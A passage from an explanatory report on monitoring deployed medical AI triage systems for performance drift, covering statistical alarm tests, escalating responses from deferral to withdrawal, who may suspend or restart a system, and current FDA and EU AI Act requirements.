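If the results are strong enough evidence against the null hypothesis, the operator looks for the most affected patient groups and collects their outcomes to recalibrate the model.

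This approach is attractive mainly because the operator sets the false-alarm rate in advance and other people can reproduce the decision. Dolin and colleagues prefer it to continual learning, in which a model keeps updating itself. Continual learning needs a steady supply of outcomes and leaves no fixed version to inspect, and the model can adapt to random noise and lose accuracy without anyone noticing. They also criticize conformal methods for tending to raise an alarm only after performance has fallen.

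Formal tests are better than irregular checks, but the null hypothesis here (H₀) is that performance is still acceptable. A hospital with few outcomes will rarely have enough evidence to reject it, even if performance has dropped. In the worked example, a monthly audit of 240 cases would miss the drop in sensitivity 29% of the time.

A system that clears patients on its own would be safer if it could continue only while recent data show that the miss rate is below the limit, rather than until data show that it is above. That requires more work. At 240 audits a month, staff would need two and a half months to reach the minimum of 598 for a 0.5% limit.

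Dolin and colleagues' test for concept shift requires outcomes, so an operator who collects them only after the inputs change could miss a concept shift. Random audits therefore have to continue even when every other signal is normal.

### Responses, from fastest to slowest

When an alarm sounds, staff should first look for a simple cause, such as a broken data feed or a new machine. They can protect patients while they investigate, because the fastest responses don't require them to know the cause.

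| Response | Time it takes | Evidence that should trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| Defer more cases | Minutes | An unexplained alarm, or a change that affects a known group of cases |
| Send all cases to humans | Minutes to hours, if staff are available | Confirmed misses above the limit, or a fault that makes the scores meaningless |
| Recalibrate | Weeks | Outcomes show that the probabilities are wrong but the ranking is sound |
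| Retrain | Months | The ranking has become worse, and no threshold satisfies both the miss limit and staff capacity |
| Withdraw | Follows a full investigation | No available version meets the target, or the system clears too few cases to be worth running |

Deferring more works best when staff can limit it to the affected cases, such as those from one scanner. Lowering the threshold for all cases creates much more work for human reviewers. In the worked example, restoring sensitivity from 90% to 98% this way would raise deferrals from 5,200 to about 7,900 a month. A lower threshold would also catch few of the new misses if their scores were very low.

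Sending everything to humans means 10,000 reviews a month, and the team in the earlier queueing example could handle only 5,500. An operator therefore needs to agree in advance where extra reviewers will come from and which cases can safely wait. Otherwise, managers may leave a faulty system running because they have no alternative.

Recalibration requires outcomes from an audit sample as well as from deferred cases. Guan and colleagues warn that retraining on new data can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses its ability to recognise conditions it previously handled well. This is especially likely with rare diseases, and an average accuracy figure may not reveal the loss. An operator should therefore test a retrained model as if it were a new one.

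Withdrawing the system can be the right choice even if a safe threshold exists. In the worked example, the system would clear only 21% of cases after 7,900 deferrals, and the savings might not cover the cost of audits and maintenance.

### Why automatic adjustment is risky

Software could adjust the threshold automatically, but the result depends on what it keeps constant. Suppose it holds the deferral rate at 52.4% to protect reviewers from overload. If prevalence rises from 5% to 15%, a fixed threshold would defer 57.2% of cases and miss 30 serious ones a month. To bring deferrals back to 52.4%, the software clears more cases, and misses rise to about 42 under the bell-curve assumption. The deferral chart stays flat, so the operator gets no warning from it.

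Software that holds sensitivity constant would instead respond to the drop in sensitivity by sending reviewers the 7,900 cases calculated above, far more than they can handle.

Automatic recalibration can also hide the cause of a fault. After the mammography software upgrade in Scotland, recalibration could have brought the recall rate back to normal without anyone learning that the images had changed. A reasonable compromise is to let software increase deferrals automatically, up to what the staff can handle, and alert a person each time it does. Only a person should be able to reduce them.

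### Who can stop the system

These responses are useful only if someone on duty has the authority to use them. ECRI, a healthcare safety nonprofit, advises hospitals to assign that authority before they introduce a tool. In Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), ECRI's president, Marcus Schabacker, also questions how much protection a nominal human review provides. A hospital can require a clinician to look at each X-ray without knowing how often that clinician catches a serious error.

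The article distinguishes between the authority to override a single result, the authority to suspend the system across a unit, and the authority to restart it. Different people should make these decisions. A radiographer who notices something wrong at night should be able to suspend the system without waiting for a committee, because a needless suspension only adds some reviews. Restarting a faulty system puts patients at risk, so that decision should rest with a named person who has seen evidence that the fault is gone. The hospital can run drills to check whether staff know what to do.

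### Planned checks after every change

Many changes have a known date, so the operator doesn't have to wait for an alarm. Staff can compare a new model with the old one on stored cases, and temporarily defer every case from new equipment. A software update to an existing machine needs the same care, even if the supplier calls it routine.

After the change, staff should chart each machine and software version separately. In the Scottish study, the AI's monthly recall rate was at most 13% before the upgrade and at least 24% after it. Even for the smallest rise, from 13% to 24%, a chart with three-standard-deviation limits would have had about a 90% chance of giving an alarm after the first 200 women. A chart that pooled all the machines would have shown a smaller rise.

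If staff keep the old reference sample after a harmless change, the tests will keep raising alarms. If software replaces the sample every month, the tests compare each month only with the one before and may never detect a slow decline. Staff can avoid both problems by replacing the sample only after a successful check.

Models that run on a supplier's computers can change without notice, so an operator should test them on a fixed set of cases at regular intervals. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 answered the same radiology exam questions twice, several months apart, and chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Some of those differences may have been ordinary inconsistency.

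### What American regulators require

The FDA is clearest about changes that a maker plans in advance. Its guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan when it reviews the device, and the maker can then carry out the listed changes without a new application for each one.

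A maker could use such a plan to specify how it will reset a threshold at a new hospital, including the data it will collect and the sensitivity it must demonstrate. The plan would not permit other changes. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also explains when a change still requires a new application. Its recommendations are for makers, not for hospitals that adjust a threshold themselves.

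The FDA has not yet settled how to measure the performance of AI devices in daily use. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), which is explicitly neither draft nor final guidance, the agency asked what should trigger closer checks and how organisations define and respond to a decline in performance. It sought views on monitoring again in an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices.

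In December, ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. Schabacker had said in November that ECRI was looking for hospitals to help develop a framework for this monitoring, but he gave no timetable. For now, American hospitals have to choose their own alarm limits.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act is more specific about duties, but most of its rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to disregard or override an output and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also monitor the system and, if they have reason to think it poses a risk, suspend its use and inform the provider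 and the authorities.

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. None of these articles sets a maximum miss rate or an audit size. A hospital could have a named overseer with a stop button and still not know that misses had increased fivefold.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk AI. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products covered by EU safety law, including medical devices.

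The start date for monitoring duties is less clear. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists 2 August 2026 as the date from which providers of AI in regulated products must monitor performance and report serious incidents. This appears to conflict with the 2028 date for the other high-risk rules, so providers should get legal advice before assuming they can wait. Separate EU rules already require makers of medical devices to monitor them after they go on sale.
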